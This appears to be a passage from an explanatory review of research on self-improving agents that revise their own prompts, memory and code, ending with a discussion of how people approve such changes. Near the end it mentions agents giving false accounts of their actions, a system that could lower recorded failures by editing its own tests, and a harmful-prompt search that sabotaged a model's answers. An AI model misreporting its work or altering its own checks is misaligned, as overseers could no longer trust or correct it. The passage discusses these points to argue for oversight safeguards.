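GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks with about a sixth as many runs on average. GRPO was clearly better on AIME, perhaps because a small model needs more than better instructions to solve competition problems. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 runs. Its lead over GRPO on that benchmark was less than three points.

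The comparison does not isolate the effect of written diagnoses, because GEPA revises prompts while GRPO updates the model's weights. In another of the paper's experiments, GEPA gained 12.4 points over the original prompts across four benchmarks, but only 6.1 when it always revised the version with the best average. It wrote its diagnoses in the same way in both cases, so about half of the gain depended on keeping versions that were good at different tasks.

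### Agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates changes to a model's weights from changes to its scaffolding, which includes the instructions, memory, tools and code around the model. Much of the work in 2026 changes the scaffolding. In *NLPG*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) pass feedback from a failed result backwards through the parts of an agent and write a correction for the part where the problem arose. Across six benchmarks, their method scored on average 8.7 points higher than the best competing method on each.

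Memory can improve in a similar way. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that extracts lessons from an agent's past runs and stores each with its source. On new tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, the lessons raised one measure of success by up to 14.3 percentage points overall and by 28.5 points on complex tasks.

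In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent revises the whole program that decides what a model stores, retrieves and sees. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, can search the code, scores and full traces of every earlier version before it writes the next. On TerminalBench-2, a test of long computer tasks, the revised program raised Opus 4.6's score to 76.4%, from 74.7% with the hand-built program it started from. The researchers developed and tested the program on the same 89 tasks, so this result is weak evidence about other tasks. On text classification, where they tested on separate examples, accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier method.

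In that study, the agent that did the rewriting was separate from the program it revised. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent edits its own instructions, tools and code, using records of its earlier attempts to improve itself. It receives no reward score during the search, but it can run local checks. Average success rose on three benchmarks with each of two model set-ups, so an agent with other evidence about its changes does not always need a score.

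### Whether explanations make revision more efficient

The argument that a system should explain its failures before it revises its rules has five premises:

1. An explanation of a failure contains more useful information than a score.
2. The explanation is true.
3. It blames the right rule.
4. The lesson holds in other cases.
5. The system acts on the lesson.

If all five hold, the system should need fewer attempts to improve than one that sees only scores.

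The claim that explanations carry more information than pass-or-fail results is the easiest to defend. A pass-or-fail result can at best halve the number of rules that might be faulty, so a system with 64 equally suspect rules needs at least six results to be sure of finding the faulty one. A correct explanation could identify it after one failure. In *optimize_anything* (2026), an optimizer reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 runs when it received separate scores for different aspects of a task, but took about 600 runs with only the total score. This experiment supports detailed feedback in general rather than written diagnoses in particular, because the added detail was only scores.

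*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested written explanations more directly. GPT-4 answered 78.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. When it retried its wrong answers knowing only that they were wrong, the total rose to 82.7%. When it also had its own explanation of each mistake, the total was 87.6%. Nearly half of this gain came from learning that an answer was wrong. GPT-4 had seen the correct answers when it wrote the explanations. The researchers removed the answers from the text, but hints probably remained.

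Without outside feedback, a model may explain a mistake it did not make. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) found that unaided reflection improved ChatGPT's answers on one set of questions and made them worse on another. Reflection was more often harmful where the first answers were reliably correct.

A false diagnosis does not always do harm, though. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a prompt optimizer wrong answers to learn from. The resulting prompts did not perform significantly worse on any of the three sets of problems tested. This is probably because the optimizer mostly added general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely learned anything from a particular question. Asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples also raised scores on two of the three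 sets.

Given these results, a better score should not be taken as proof that the diagnosis was right. The main comparisons used 30 trials per method, enough to detect a large effect about 79% of the time. Comparisons that also tested each new prompt on a validation set had only five trials and could easily have missed a large effect.

Finding the cause of a failure is difficult even for specialized programs. DeFA found the exact step that made an agent's task fail in only about half of the traces on a standard test. GEPA reduces this difficulty by revising its prompts in turn, so it never has to decide which one is most at fault, and by discarding revisions that don't help. Lee and colleagues describe a coding agent that looked for the cause by comparing failures. Two versions with different repairs but the same change to the prompt had both done worse than the original. The agent identified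 the prompt change as the likely cause, tested the repairs without it, and eventually switched to a safer addition, which produced the best version of the run.

There is good evidence that some lessons generalize. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points. The text-classification program from *Meta-Harness* averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best earlier method. The prompts and the program both came from searches that tried many revisions and kept the best, so these results don't show that a typical lesson from a single failure would generalize.

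The weakest assumption behind these systems is that they act on the lessons they store. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four frameworks in which agents reuse past experience. When they replaced the stored lessons with corrupted text, irrelevant text or meaningless symbols, the agents did about as well as before on most tasks. Replacing full records of successful attempts with records from unrelated tasks hurt performance much more. In a framework that stored only lessons, removing them made performance worse, but replacing them with symbols hardly did, so the agents may have benefited from the mere presence of a block of text. The pattern was similar for larger models, although lessons and full records mattered about equally on some knowledge tests.

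Lee and colleagues found something similar when they varied what the coding agent could read.

| Information about earlier versions | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The summaries added almost nothing, perhaps because they left out details the agent needed. The agent with full traces still had to work out what had gone wrong, so the result is a reason to keep the evidence rather than replace it with a short explanation, not a reason to skip diagnosis. A one-line explanation that suits an operator can be a poor basis for revising rules, even when a program does the revising.

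### Who approves a change

In TEIRESIAS, the expert decided whether to approve a new rule, but many newer systems accept changes without an expert's approval. According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), the self-revising agents it compares accept a change either because the model judges it useful or because a single overall score improves. The model's judgement is weak evidence, since the same misunderstanding can produce both the revision and the approval. An overall score is better evidence, but it can hide serious mistakes.

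Suppose the delivery robot itself had proposed that its detector ignore any glow that shifts across a car's bodywork. This change raises the share of correct decisions on the company's 100 recorded stops from 60% to 88%, so a company that automatically accepted any gain in accuracy would install it. But the regression test showed that the change makes the robot worse overall, because the detector then misses eight real reversing lights.

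A person could catch this, but only with more information than the rule and the new accuracy figure. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026), which describes a system that revises the programs behind AI benchmarks, requires each proposal to include evidence, the expected direction of the score, the risks and a plan for undoing the change. For the robot's proposal, an approver would need:

- the old and new versions of the rule, and the situations in which they differ;
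- the camera frames from the original failure, as well as the robot's description of them;
- the reason for blaming the detector instead of the 20% limit, with the replay that supports it;
- every recorded decision that would change, with the eight missed reversing lights at the top;
- results on cases that played no part in writing the rule;
- the steps for restoring the old version.

The original evidence matters to an approver because agents sometimes give false accounts of their own actions. Test results are also important, since a rule's effect may not be obvious from its wording. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful prompts, it found one that added trivia to ordinary instructions, such as the fact that honey never spoils. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME fell from 76% to 10% because it ended most of its responses with the literal answer placeholder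 instead of an answer. An approver who read only the prompt might have thought it odd but harmless.

People can approve a revision more easily when it is written in words or code. Lee and colleagues point out that a reader can spot a program that has just memorized answers, but that memorization is much harder to see in a model's weights. Smith and colleagues planned an editor that would show users the Critic's analysis and let them consider alternative repairs. With it, a geologist could have rejected a higher limit by pointing out that the fault was unusual, without having to understand the program.

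A person cannot review hundreds of proposals a day with this much care, so a company has to decide which changes need approval. The robot could safely update its count of reflections without approval. Changes to the detector should go to a developer. Changes to the penalties for waiting and collisions should go to the people responsible for the service, because they alter how much danger is allowed in the robot's operation.

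The system should also be unable to edit the tests or the approval procedure, because otherwise a robot could reduce its recorded failures by changing what counts as a failure. In *Meta-Harness*, the coding agent is told which files it may change, and when the researchers set aside final test examples, it never sees the results on them. The system in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* can revise how it manages its memory, but not the underlying model or the procedure that makes the revisions.
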